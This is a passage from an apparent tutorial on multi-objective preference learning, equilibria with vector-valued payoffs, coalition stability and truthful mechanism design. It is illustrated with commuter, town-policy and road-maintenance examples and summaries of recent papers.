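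Another reply is to expect people to form their preferences as they go. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside or next to a tumour. A doctor might aim to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour, insist on at least 90 per cent, and refuse any plan that gives the bladder 601 centigrays or more. If the plans with 95 per cent coverage all come close to the bladder limit, the doctor can lower the target and see new plans. Chen and colleagues note that moving a target can change how people rank the options. But their model treats each stated limit as a noisy measurement of a fixed ideal limit, so it can't distinguish a doctor who is discovering a preference from one who is forming it. Asking the doctor again in a different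 way would at least show whether the answers are stable.

When planners rescale objectives to run from 0 to 1, the meaning of a weight also depends on the range of options, as it did for the Volta dams. For the commuter who values a minute at 50 cents, fares from 5 to 20 euros and times from 10 to 30 minutes give rescaled weights of 0.6 on cost and 0.4 on time. Adding a 65-euro limousine should raise the weight on cost to about 0.86, because the scale now covers 60 euros instead of 15. A commuter who keeps the old weights has unknowingly agreed to pay 2 euros a minute. Planners can best prevent this by asking about specific amounts, as Keeney and Raiffa's trade-off questions do, and then reading the resulting exchange rate back to the person.

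People also struggle to judge outcomes they have never experienced, such as a change in the survival rate on a transplant list. The heart study's interface translated percentages into numbers of people, showing in one comparison that a survival rate 13.8 percentage points higher meant 692 fewer deaths a year. This makes the stakes easier to understand but doesn't convey what it's like to wait for a heart, so a planner could also consult patients who have waited for one.

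### Fatigue and interviews by language models

People in the heart study who gave up answered 8.3 questions on average before stopping, and the researchers left them out, so the results describe people patient enough to answer about 40. *CRED* (2026), a study of how robots can learn people's preferences, limited both the number of questions per task, to six, and the number of methods it compared, to avoid tiring its 25 participants.

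One remedy is to let people speak freely so that each answer provides more information. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model that conducts the conversation with a probability distribution over weights. The program can ask for comparisons, firm rules or statements about which objective matters more, and it chooses the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. It starts with information from a survey of investors.

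Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five kinds of investor, each played by another language model with hidden preference weights, and a catalogue of 75 portfolios. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems started above 0.65, and their regret after five questions was still more than ten times GUIDE's. With more questions, GUIDE's recommendations sometimes got worse, and for two of the investors a version that asked only pairwise questions ended with lower regret. The simulated investors all had linear utilities and showed no fatigue, so we don't yet know how well GUIDE works with people.

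In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour on general topics about their psychology. The participants also answered 25 questions about dilemmas that required trading off competing values. A second model predicted 40.0 per cent of their answers correctly from the full interview and 39.2 per cent without any information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was correct 40.7 per cent of the time. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones.

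A better predictor would probably not have helped much. Su and colleagues had another model examine the errors on the multiple-choice dilemmas, and in 85 per cent of them it found nothing in the interview that pointed to the person's actual choice. The interviews did improve predictions of personality type, so they contained information about the person, but little that bore on the dilemmas. By contrast, *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) found that interviews about people's taste in images were essential to predicting how they would rate images. A planner who wants to know how a resident trades speed against clean air should therefore probably ask about that trade-off specifically.

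### Changing preferences

People's preferences can change, for example after a new baby or a new job, and their old answers can then be misleading. Reymond and colleagues assume that 5 per cent of answers may not fit the person's utility function, which covers both mistakes and changes of mind. No answer can then rule out a function completely, but the program adapts slowly. If a resident gives ten answers that favour one function over another and then changes their mind, it takes ten answers in the other direction before the program rates the two functions as equally likely again. Planners can give recent answers more weight, but they then need more questions to learn a preference that hasn't changed. For important decisions, it is probably better to ask people now and then whether they still agree with the result.

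### Choices that fit several utility functions

The resident who chose B over A could have either the product utility or the one with an air-quality threshold. The town doesn't need to find out which, because B is the best of its four policies under both. But suppose engineers later develop a policy that scores (5, 3.5). Its product is 17.5, higher than B's 16, but its air quality is below the threshold. The new policy is then best under the product utility, while B is still best under the other, and the resident's earlier answers aren't enough to tell which utility they have.

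This is one reason researchers disagree about which options to show. Zintgraf and colleagues show only achievable policies, because impossible ones waste people's time and may raise false hopes. Zilberstein and colleagues include hypothetical results so that the learned function will still be useful when donor numbers or medical practice change. The first approach seems better for a single choice from a fixed list, but there is more reason to use the second for a transplant system that will need revising for decades.

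However, learning a function that works for every possible list can be impractical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the option with the highest total utility for just two people can require exponentially more information as the number of objectives grows, if we know only that utilities never fall when an objective improves. Planners therefore have to assume some structure, such as linearity, and check that assumption with questions they didn't use to fit the function.

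Choices between guaranteed outcomes can't distinguish some utility functions from each other. For example, the product of two scores and the square root of that product rank all guaranteed outcomes in the same order, but a gamble can distinguish them. Suppose someone can have (4, 4) for certain or a coin flip between (6, 6) and (1, 1). They will take the coin flip if they maximise the expected product, which is 18.5 for the flip and 16 for the certain outcome, but not if they maximise the expected square root, which is 3.5 for the flip and 4 for the certain outcome. Choices alone, even between gambles, can't show whether one resident gains more from a policy than another, because doubling all of a person's utilities changes none of their choices.

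## Stable outcomes when each agent has its own utility function

Once we know each agent's utility function, we can ask which joint policies the agents would stick to. The two commuters show how much this depends on their preferences. A shared taxi costs each 10 euros, a taxi alone costs 20, and the train costs 5. The trip takes 10 minutes by taxi and 30 by train. Suppose both commuters have the same linear utility function, with some weight on cost and the rest on time.

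| Weight on cost | Shared taxi | Taxi alone | Train | Best choice for each commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −15 | −17.5 | The taxi, whatever the other does |
| 0.7 | −10 | −17 | −12.5 | The same as the other |
| 0.9 | −10 | −19 | −7.5 | The train, whatever the other does |

The fares and times are the same in every row. At 0.5 the commuters share a taxi, and at 0.9 they both take the train. Between 4/7 (about 0.57) and 0.8, each wants to do what the other does, which game theorists call a coordination game.

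At 0.7 both commuters would be happiest in a shared taxi, but a commuter who takes one alone gets −17. The taxi is worth this risk only if the other commuter is at least 64 per cent likely to take it. Two commuters who can't talk to each other could therefore take the train every day, and neither could do better by switching alone. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that agents with several stable joint policies still have to agree on one. If they meet repeatedly, a spiteful agent may disrupt the agreed policy to get a better deal next time.

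### Nash equilibrium with vector payoffs

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own part alone. In a one-shot game, an agent's policy is usually called a strategy. It is pure if the agent always takes the same action and mixed if the agent chooses at random. Let $\mathbf{p}_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff vector, $s_i^*$ its strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ the strategies of all the others. Under SER, which applies utility to the average vector, an equilibrium requires

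$$u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*)]\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)]\big)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$. Under ESR, which averages the utilities, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*))\big].$$

ESR adds no new difficulty, because we can replace every payoff vector with its utility, as in the commuters' table, and get an ordinary game, called the trade-off game. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

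His proof doesn't carry over to SER. In an ordinary game, if two strategies are equally good replies to what the others do, any random mix of them is just as good. Under SER with a non-linear utility, the mix can be better or worse than both.

### A condition that guarantees an equilibrium

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, proved that an SER equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

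$$u(\lambda \mathbf{x} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{y}) \ \ge\ \min\{u(\mathbf{x}), u(\mathbf{y})\} \quad \text{for all } \lambda \in [0,1].$$

People with such utilities tend to like balance. The product of two non-negative scores is an example.

The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single action in a new game. A player with three actions then has infinitely many to choose from, one for each way of dividing the probability among the three. These choices form a closed, bounded and convex set, in this case a triangle. If the player mixes two strategies, the average payoff vector is the same mixture of the two average vectors, so the utility of the mix is at least the lower of the two utilities. So if two strategies are both best replies, every mix of them is too. Because utility is also continuous, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a joint strategy in which everyone is playing a best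 reply, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

The theorem also requires continuous utility functions. The resident who values a policy at its speed score if air quality is at least 4, and at zero otherwise, has a quasiconcave utility function, but it jumps when air quality reaches 4. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a game that includes this resident.

### Matching pennies without an equilibrium

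The guarantee no longer holds if players prefer extremes. Röpke and colleagues constructed a game in which both players have the utility function $p_1^2 + p_2^2$, so (2, 0) has a utility of 4 but the balanced vector (1, 1) has a utility of 2. Each cell gives the row player's vector and then the column player's.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
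| Row plays B | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

If we replace the vectors with their utilities, the row player gets 4 when the two actions match and 1 when they don't, and the column player gets the reverse. This is matching pennies. Under ESR it has one equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin and has an expected utility of 2.5.

Under SER the same coin tosses give each player an average vector of (0.75, 0.75), which is worth 1.125. The row player could instead play A every time and get (1.5, 0), worth 2.25. No mixed strategy can be a best reply, because with this utility function a mix of two different vectors is always worth less than the better of them, and the two actions never give a player the same average vector. That leaves the four pure combinations, and in each of them one player would gain by switching, so the game has no SER equilibrium.

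Someone might reply that few people prefer extremes so strongly, and economists do usually assume a taste for balance. But one such player can be enough. Rădulescu and colleagues had already shown this in 2020 with what they call the (Im)balancing act game, in which both players receive the same vector:

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
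| Row plays M | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Row plays R | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The row player's utility is again the sum of squares, while the column player's is the product. Whatever the row player does, the column player can bring the average back to (2, 2). The row player can then unbalance it again by choosing L or R, so no outcome is stable.

### Pure equilibria and players with different criteria

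If both players use pure strategies and each cell of the payoff matrix has a fixed payoff, there is nothing to average, so SER and ESR give the outcome the same utility. Röpke and colleagues use this to prove that every pure SER equilibrium is also an ESR equilibrium. In a pure SER equilibrium, each player's action gives at least as much utility as any alternative, including every other single action. Under ESR, the utility of a mixed strategy is the average of its actions' utilities, so a player who can't gain by switching to another single action can't gain by switching to a mix.

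The converse fails because a mix of actions can have higher utility under SER than any single action in it. In one of their examples, two players each get (1, 0) if both play A, (0, 1) if they play differently, and (−10, 0) if both play B. The utility of a payoff $(p_1, p_2)$ is $0.1p_1$ plus the product of the two numbers, with negative numbers counted as zero in the product. Under ESR the only equilibrium is for both to play A, with a utility of 0.1. Under SER a player whose partner always plays A can do better by playing A 55 per cent of the time. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which gives both players a utility of 0.3025. This is an SER equilibrium, as is the same arrangement with the roles reversed, and the two criteria have no equilibrium in common.

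The pure equilibria are the same under both criteria if every utility function is quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never better than the better of the two. We can then find any pure equilibria that exist by converting the vectors into utilities and checking each cell of the resulting table. Extra objectives add little work because they only affect the utility calculation.

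Players may also use different criteria in the same game. Röpke and colleagues describe a small gym where an occasional visitor and an athlete each choose between running and lifting weights. The payoffs are gains in cardiovascular health and strength, and both players gain less if they want the same equipment.

| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor runs | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
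| Visitor lifts | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The visitor judges each workout separately, with the utility $p_1^2 + p_2$, and always prefers to run. The athlete's utility is the product of the two average gains over many sessions. If the visitor always runs, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, so doing only one of them is worth 4. Doing each half of the time gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25, so in equilibrium the visitor always runs and the athlete splits sessions evenly. A designer who wrongly applied ESR to the athlete would consider running every day just as good as alternating.

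In such mixed groups, a pure equilibrium under SER remains an equilibrium even if some players switch to ESR, so a designer who finds one doesn't need to know which criterion each player uses.

### Recommendations from outside

If the players can't settle on a joint action by themselves, a device could coordinate them. Robert Aumann proposed this approach, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. The device draws a joint action at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately recommends to each player their part of it. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring their recommendation while the others follow theirs.

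The usual example of a correlated equilibrium is in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. In the equilibrium where the drivers randomize independently, each expects about 4.67. If half of the time a device tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one, chosen at random, to drive on and the other to swerve, each expects 5.25.

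With vector payoffs and SER, the result depends on how long a recommendation lasts. In a single-signal equilibrium, the players receive one recommendation and judge the average outcome given that recommendation. Rădulescu and colleagues compare this to an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. In a multi-signal equilibrium, the recommendation changes every round and the players judge the average outcome across all recommendations.

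For the (Im)balancing act game, they propose always recommending M to the column player and recommending L to the row player 75 per cent of the time, and R otherwise. A row player told to play L expects (3, 1), worth 10. Switching to R would give (1, 3), also worth 10, and switching to M would be worth only 8. The column player expects (2.5, 1.5) from M, worth 3.75, and neither L nor R is worth more. The proposal therefore meets their definition of a single-signal equilibrium, although the game has no Nash equilibrium. It is not a multi-signal equilibrium, because the row player's average payoff across recommendations is (2.5, 1.5), worth 8.5, while always playing L would be worth 10. They argue that the game has no multi-signal equilibrium.

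However, their single-signal definition considers only switches to another single action. The column player could also play M and R half of the time each, which gives an average of (2, 2), worth 4 instead of 3.75. Since players judge averages under SER, there is no obvious reason to rule out this mix, and if we allow it, this proposal is no longer stable.

Rădulescu and colleagues also tested the recommendations on learning agents, in 100 trials of 10,000 rounds each. The agents followed the recommendations for 500 rounds and then chose freely. Without recommendations, agents in the (Im)balancing act game kept cycling between outcomes. With them, agents kept returning to the recommended actions in the single-signal case but drifted away in the multi-signal case.

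The agents in the single-signal trials were allowed to mix actions, so their obedience seems to contradict the calculation above. But after the first 500 rounds they tried random actions only about 100 times per trial on average, which may have been too few for the column player to learn what R was worth.

A third game had three outcomes that Rădulescu and colleagues list as pure Nash equilibria. Without recommendations, the agents ended up in one of these about 95 per cent of the time, with average utilities of 13.98 and 4.38. Recommendations that alternated at random between the best two outcomes raised the averages to 14.99 and 5. However, two of the three outcomes are not quite Nash equilibria. In one of them, the column player gets (4, 1), worth 4, but could get about 4.08 by playing a different action one time in six.

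### Choosing a strategy for a whole month

*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of treating each mixed strategy as a single action. It proves that every multi-objective game with continuous utilities is equivalent to a continuous game, in which players can choose from infinitely many actions, such as every price between 1 and 2 euros. It also proves the reverse when each player's options in the continuous game form a convex set.

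The reverse direction uses a game whose payoff vector lists the probabilities with which the players choose each action. If one player chooses between two actions with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, and the other with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, both receive (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3). The players' utility functions then convert this vector into the payoffs of the original game. A price war between two firms can thus become a game in which each firm has two actions, and the team solved one this way with an algorithm for multi-objective games.

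Every continuous game has an equilibrium if players may choose among their actions at random. Because of the equivalence, the multi-objective game also has an equilibrium if players may choose at random among mixed strategies, which the researchers call a hierarchical strategy. This holds whenever the utilities are continuous, even if they aren't quasiconcave.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose the players judge their average payoff over a month. Each tosses a coin on the first day to choose A or B, then plays that choice all month. Each expects a utility of 2.5, and neither can do better with any other plan, including a fresh coin toss every day. But this holds only if they can't react during the month, because after one day each would know what the other was playing, and whoever was losing would want to switch.

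### Non-linear utilities and the public good

An equilibrium can exist and still be bad for everyone. In a public goods game, each player either keeps some coins or invests them in a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor $f$ and divided equally. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, treat the share of the pot and the coins kept as two objectives. A player's utility is

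$$u = (\text{share of the pot})^{\beta} + \text{coins kept}.$$

They describe players with $\beta$ below 1 as risk-averse and those with $\beta$ above 1 as risk-seeking, because the return from the pot depends on the other players and on $f$, which may be uncertain. The table shows one player's utility when two players have 4 coins each and $f$ is 1.5.

| $\beta$ | Both invest | Only the other invests | Only this player invests | Neither invests |
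|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 4 |

With $\beta = 1$, this is the familiar dilemma in which keeping the coins is better whatever the other player does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. With $\beta = 2$, investing is always better. With $\beta = 0.5$, each player does best by keeping the coins at least 95 per cent of the time, and both players do worse if they both invest than if neither does.

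Orzan and colleagues trained a population of independent agents on games like this and found a similar pattern. Risk-averse utilities strongly reduced cooperation, whether or not the agents were certain about $f$. When the agents were uncertain, risk-seeking utilities increased cooperation in games where keeping the coins would otherwise be the dominant strategy.

It is less clear whether attitudes to risk explain this. The agents use SER, so variation around the average return doesn't affect their utility, and $\beta$ mostly measures how much they value a larger average return from the pot. The result also depends on the units. If we count the same coins in tens, each player has 0.4 units. With $\beta = 2$, joint investment is then worth 0.36, while keeping the coins when the other player invests is worth 0.49. Keeping the coins is again better whatever the other player does.

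### Dominated equilibria

In the public goods game with $\beta = 1$, joint investment is better for both players than the equilibrium. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, asked whether something similar happens to agents with a team reward, who at least agree about which outcomes dominate which. Their game has these shared payoffs:

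| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays L | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Row plays R | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They searched a fine grid of strategies and weights for SER equilibria. With linear utilities, every pair of weights had at least one undominated equilibrium. With the utility $p_1^{w}p_2^{1-w}$, a weighted version of the product, some pairs had only dominated equilibria. A grid search can't prove this, but we can check one case directly. Suppose the row player cares only about the first objective, and the column player has $w = 0.41$. The row player always chooses L, and the column player's best reply is to play L 52.5 per cent of the time. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives (2.05, 1.475). If the row player instead played L 78 per cent of the time and the column player 59 per cent, they would get slightly more than 2.05 on the first objective and 1.50 on the second.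 But this outcome isn't stable, because each player would have a reason to change strategy.

The loss in that example is small, but it can be larger when the players want opposite things. If the column player cares only about the second objective, it always chooses R. The row player then gets 1 on the first objective either way and has no reason to play R, even though doing so would raise the second objective from 2 to 3. None of the 100 learning runs with these preferences ended at (1, 3).

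Removing dominated joint policies before looking for a stable one may therefore eliminate the only equilibrium, and the designer would then wrongly conclude that there is none.

### Pareto-Nash equilibria

Unlike the equilibria above, a Pareto-Nash equilibrium does not require known utility functions. It is a joint policy in which no agent can change only its own policy and get an average payoff vector that dominates its current one. Shapley and Rigby described equilibria of this kind in 1959.

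*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that every finite game, including sequential ones, has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. One can be found by giving each agent any weights above zero and finding a Nash equilibrium of the resulting weighted game. If an agent could move to a dominating vector, its weighted sum would rise, so the joint policy wouldn't have been an equilibrium. The paper also proves that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be found this way with suitable weights, which may differ between agents. This holds even though no weighting selects the town's compromise B, because agents here may choose at random, and a coin flip between A and C dominates B on average.

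The definition that provides this guarantee can rule out very little. In the commuting game, the taxi is always faster and more expensive, so no plan dominates another. Every joint policy is therefore a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, including one where a commuter pays 20 euros every day to take a taxi alone. Every joint policy is also a Pareto-Nash equilibrium in the (Im)balancing act game, where the two numbers always add up to 4, although players with the utilities above would never settle on one.

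Lin and colleagues nevertheless consider Pareto-Nash equilibria more suitable than utility-based ones, partly because ESR can select a policy that is dominated on average. For example, ESR prefers B to the town's daily coin flip. Selecting such a policy counts against ESR only if the agents will receive the average.

The better argument for learning without fixed weights is practical, since the right weights may change. Two neighbouring traffic signals, for example, may need to balance throughput against fairness between queues differently at rush hour and at night. The learner can explore the environment without knowing the weights, then compute an approximate equilibrium for any weights chosen later. In four small test problems, the resulting policies were closer to equilibrium than those of the other methods. Most of the benefit came from exploration, and it disappeared when the researchers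 made the important states easy to reach. The method also needs a program that can solve ordinary games exactly, which is hard for large games, and it may return only one of several equilibria.

### Binding agreements

Agents who can make binding agreements can choose a joint policy that is better for all of them, even though each would gain by breaking it. Rădulescu and colleagues describe this as the advantage of negotiation over stability. In the public goods game, two players with $\beta = 1$ could sign a contract to invest and get 6 each instead of 4.

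When agents share a team reward, a coverage set can be the list of options they negotiate over. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, for example, three software agents bargain over outcomes. If each outcome has a vector of results, all three can discard the dominated outcomes and bargain over the rest. Removing dominated options is safer here than in a search for equilibria, because a contract can hold the agents to a policy that isn't stable.

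With individual rewards there may be no such list, since a joint policy can be undominated for one agent and dominated for another. Negotiation can still help, sometimes by creating an option that wasn't in the game. Suppose commuter X has a weight of 0.5 on cost and Y has 0.9. In equilibrium, X takes a taxi alone for 20 euros and Y takes the train. Y would refuse to share a taxi for 10 euros, because Y's utility would be −10, compared with −7.5 for the train. But if X pays 15 euros of the fare and Y pays 5, X saves 5 euros, and Y pays the same as for the train and arrives 20 minutes earlier. This dominates the equilibrium for both of them, so they can agree on it without revealing their weights.

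Both are better off than in the equilibrium if X pays between about 12.78 and 20 euros, so they still have to bargain over the fare. They could settle it with a rule such as the Nash bargaining product. Once they agree on a split of 15 and 5 euros, only the split needs enforcing, since both then prefer the taxi to the train.

### Coalitions that keep breaking up

Agents may also have to decide whom to cooperate with. A division into groups is individually stable if nobody wants to leave their group, either to be alone or to join another group whose members would be no worse off for accepting them. Such a division may not exist, even when the agents' utilities are linear and almost identical.

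Suppose three commuters, X, Y and Z, can share a car that seats two. Each pair has known scores for speed and comfort, which depend on where the two live and how they drive. X and Y give speed a weight of 0.51, and Z gives it 0.49.

| Group | Speed, comfort | Worth to X | Worth to Y | Worth to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | (5, 5) | 5.00 | 5.00 | |
| Y and Z | (6, 4) | | 5.02 | 4.98 |
| X and Z | (4, 6) | 4.98 | | 5.02 |
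| Anyone alone | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If X and Y share the car, Y would rather go with Z, who is alone and glad to accept. Z would then rather go with X, and X would rather go with Y, which brings them back to the first pairing. If all three travel alone, any two of them want to team up, so no arrangement is individually stable.

The same cycle occurs with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, or any other weights equally far above and below 0.5. If all three agents had the same weights, they would rank the pairs in the same order, and the two agents in the best pair would have no reason to leave it. Nearly identical preferences therefore don't guarantee that stable groups exist.

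But as the weights get closer, the commuters gain less from each switch. In the table nobody gains more than 0.04 points, so a cancellation fee worth 0.05 points would keep any pair together.

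## When agents' preferences are private

Suppose three residents of the town, Mia, Noah and Omar, have to agree on how much weight the traffic system gives to speed, with the rest going to air quality. Mia wants 0.2, Noah 0.4 and Omar 0.9, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. The town asks for their numbers and uses the average, the default compromise that Rădulescu and colleagues suggest for linear utilities. If everyone is honest, the average is 0.5. But if Noah reports 0.1, the average drops to (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4, the weight he wanted.

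Noah's lie can change the policy as well as the number. At 0.5, A and C are tied, but at 0.4 the town chooses C. Noah values A at 4 and C at 6, while Omar values A at 9 and C at 1. If the tie would have gone to A, Noah gains 2 points from the lie and Omar loses 8.

Mia and Omar can lie too. Mia's best report is 0 and Omar's is 1. Noah's best response is then 0.2, which brings the average back to 0.4. Nobody can then gain by changing their report, but none of the three reports is true. Asking better questions wouldn't help, because the residents already know their own weights.

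### The median rule

The town could use the median, the middle of the three reports, which is 0.4. Omar, who wants 0.9, can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, and Mia can move it only by reporting more than 0.4. Either change would take the result further from what that person wants. Noah already has what he wants. This rule is called truthful, meaning that honesty is at least as good for each person as any lie, whatever the others report.

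Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only truthful rule without randomness is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. Under other rules, someone will sometimes do better by backing their second choice to keep out their third. With only two outcomes, majority voting is truthful. According to *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010), this theorem and related results led researchers to look for less ambitious rules.

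The theorem doesn't apply to the median here because the median only has to work for single-peaked preferences, not for every ranking. Each resident has a favourite weight and likes other weights less the further they are from it in either direction, so nobody ranks 0.2 first, 0.9 second and 0.4 last. This is a reasonable assumption with two objectives and linear utilities. Raising the weight on speed moves the chosen policy along the front in one direction, so a resident's utility never rises again once it has started to fall.

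The same residents may not have single-peaked preferences if they vote on the policies directly. Suppose the town orders A, B and C from fastest to cleanest and chooses the median favourite. Mia's favourite is C. Noah now has the product utility, so his favourite is B. Omar's weight on speed is now only 0.55, so he values A at 5.5, C at 4.5 and B at 4. Because he likes the middle policy least, he can gain by lying. If all three are honest, B wins. If Omar claims to like C best, C wins, and he gets 4.5 instead of 4.

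With three or more objectives, the medians of the weights may not add up to 1, and rescaling them can again give people a reason to lie. Suppose three people want weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) on speed, air and quiet. The medians are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.9. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives speed about 0.44, more than the 0.4 the second person wants. If that person reports 1/3 for speed and adds the difference to air, the rescaled weights become 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. These differ from the weights the person wants by a total of 0.28, compared with 0.33 after an honest report.

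### Payments that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead to good outcomes even when people act in their own interest. Its best-known tool is a system of payments named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG). Each person reports what every outcome is worth to them in money, and the planner chooses the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total. Each person then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

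$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*),$$

where $\hat v_j(x)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for outcome $x$.

Suppose a point of utility is worth 5 euros a month to Mia and Noah and 10 euros to Omar, and the original weights apply.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | €10 | €20 | €40 |
| Noah | €20 | €20 | €30 |
| Omar | €90 | €40 | €10 |
| Total | €120 | €80 | €80 |

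The town chooses A. Without Omar it would have chosen C, which is worth 70 euros to Mia and Noah together, while A is worth only 30 to them. Omar therefore pays the difference of 40 euros. Mia and Noah pay nothing, because the town would still choose A if either of them were absent. If Mia claims that C is worth 90 euros to her, C wins with a total of 130. A is worth 110 euros to Noah and Omar together and C only 40, so Mia pays the difference of 70 euros for something worth 40 to her.

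Honesty is best in general because the payment makes each person's interests match the group's. After paying, each person has their own value plus everyone else's reported value, minus an amount they can't influence. They therefore want the planner to maximise the total of their true value and the others' reported values, which the planner does if they report their own value honestly.

The payments can't prevent collusion. If Mia and Noah each overstate the value of C by 100 euros, C wins by enough that neither of them changes the outcome alone, so neither pays anything. The town also can't simply return Omar's 40 euros to the other two. Mia could then claim that C is worth 60 euros to her. A would still win, but Omar's payment, and so the refund, would rise to 60 euros. Since values are in euros, someone for whom 90 euros is a small sum also has more influence.

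VCG also maximises a sum, which may not be what the designer wants. *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* (2015) explains that there is no general technique for other goals and that no truthful mechanism can achieve some of them. One such goal is minimising the largest cost to any agent. With $n$ agents, VCG guarantees only that this cost is at most $n$ times the smallest possible. This is because the largest cost can't exceed the total cost, VCG minimises the total, and the total under the best outcome for this goal is at most $n$ times that outcome's largest cost. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate for two natural problems* (2017) proves that for some realistic problems no truthful mechanism can guarantee anything better. A designer who cares most about the worst-off person may therefore have to choose between that goal and honest reports.

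### A tender for road maintenance

*Planning under Uncertainty for Coordinating Infrastructural Maintenance* (Scharpff, Spaan and colleagues, 2013) applies mechanism design to a problem with several objectives. A road authority is responsible for a highway network's quality, traffic flow and maintenance costs, but independent contractors do the work. Only the contractors know their costs, and jobs may take longer than planned. The authority has to coordinate the jobs because two on parallel roads in the same week can cause long delays. The mechanism rewards or fines contractors for their effect on the network, and they weigh these rewards and fines against their own revenues and costs.

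An invented example with two contractors shows how the objectives fit into VCG.

| Plan | Contractor 1's cost | Contractor 2's cost | Traffic delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same week | €200,000 | €200,000 | 40,000 hours |
| Different weeks | €300,000 | €250,000 | 20,000 hours |
| Nights only | €450,000 | €400,000 | 5,000 hours |

The authority puts a price on an hour of delay and adds the cost of delays to the contractors' costs, as if traffic were another participant. Below 7.50 euros an hour, the cheapest plan is to do both jobs in the same week. Between 7.50 and 20 euros, it is cheapest to do them in different weeks, and above 20 euros, to work at night. These three plans form a convex coverage set. As Rădulescu and colleagues point out, the contractors have reason to be honest at every price, so the authority can compute the whole set first, then choose the price knowing what each trade-off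 would cost.

However, this reasoning takes the price as given. If the price is 10 euros and contractor 1 overstates its cost for different weeks by 60,000 euros, the authority chooses the same week. Contractor 1's own cost falls from 300,000 to 200,000 euros, but it must also pay a fine of 150,000 euros for the harm to contractor 2 and traffic. Its total is then 350,000 euros, which is 50,000 more than with different weeks, when it would pay no fine.

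But suppose the authority sees the inflated cost, decides that shorter delays are too expensive and lowers the price to 5 euros. It still chooses the same week, but the fine is now only 50,000 euros, so contractor 1's total is 250,000 and it has gained by lying. To give the contractors no reason to lie, the authority must set the price independently of their reports, for example from a separate study of what drivers' time is worth. But it then loses some of the benefit of seeing the costs before it decides.

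### Thresholds and approximate planning

VCG also assumes that the planner finds the best outcome, which is often impossible in large problems. Suppose the town's program guarantees only an outcome with at least 60 per cent of the highest possible total. If everyone reports honestly, it might return C, with a total of 80 euros out of a possible 120. If Omar claims that A is worth 190 euros to him, A's total rises to 220 and C no longer meets the guarantee, so the program has to return A. Omar is left with 50 euros after paying 40, but would have been left with only 10 if he had reported honestly.

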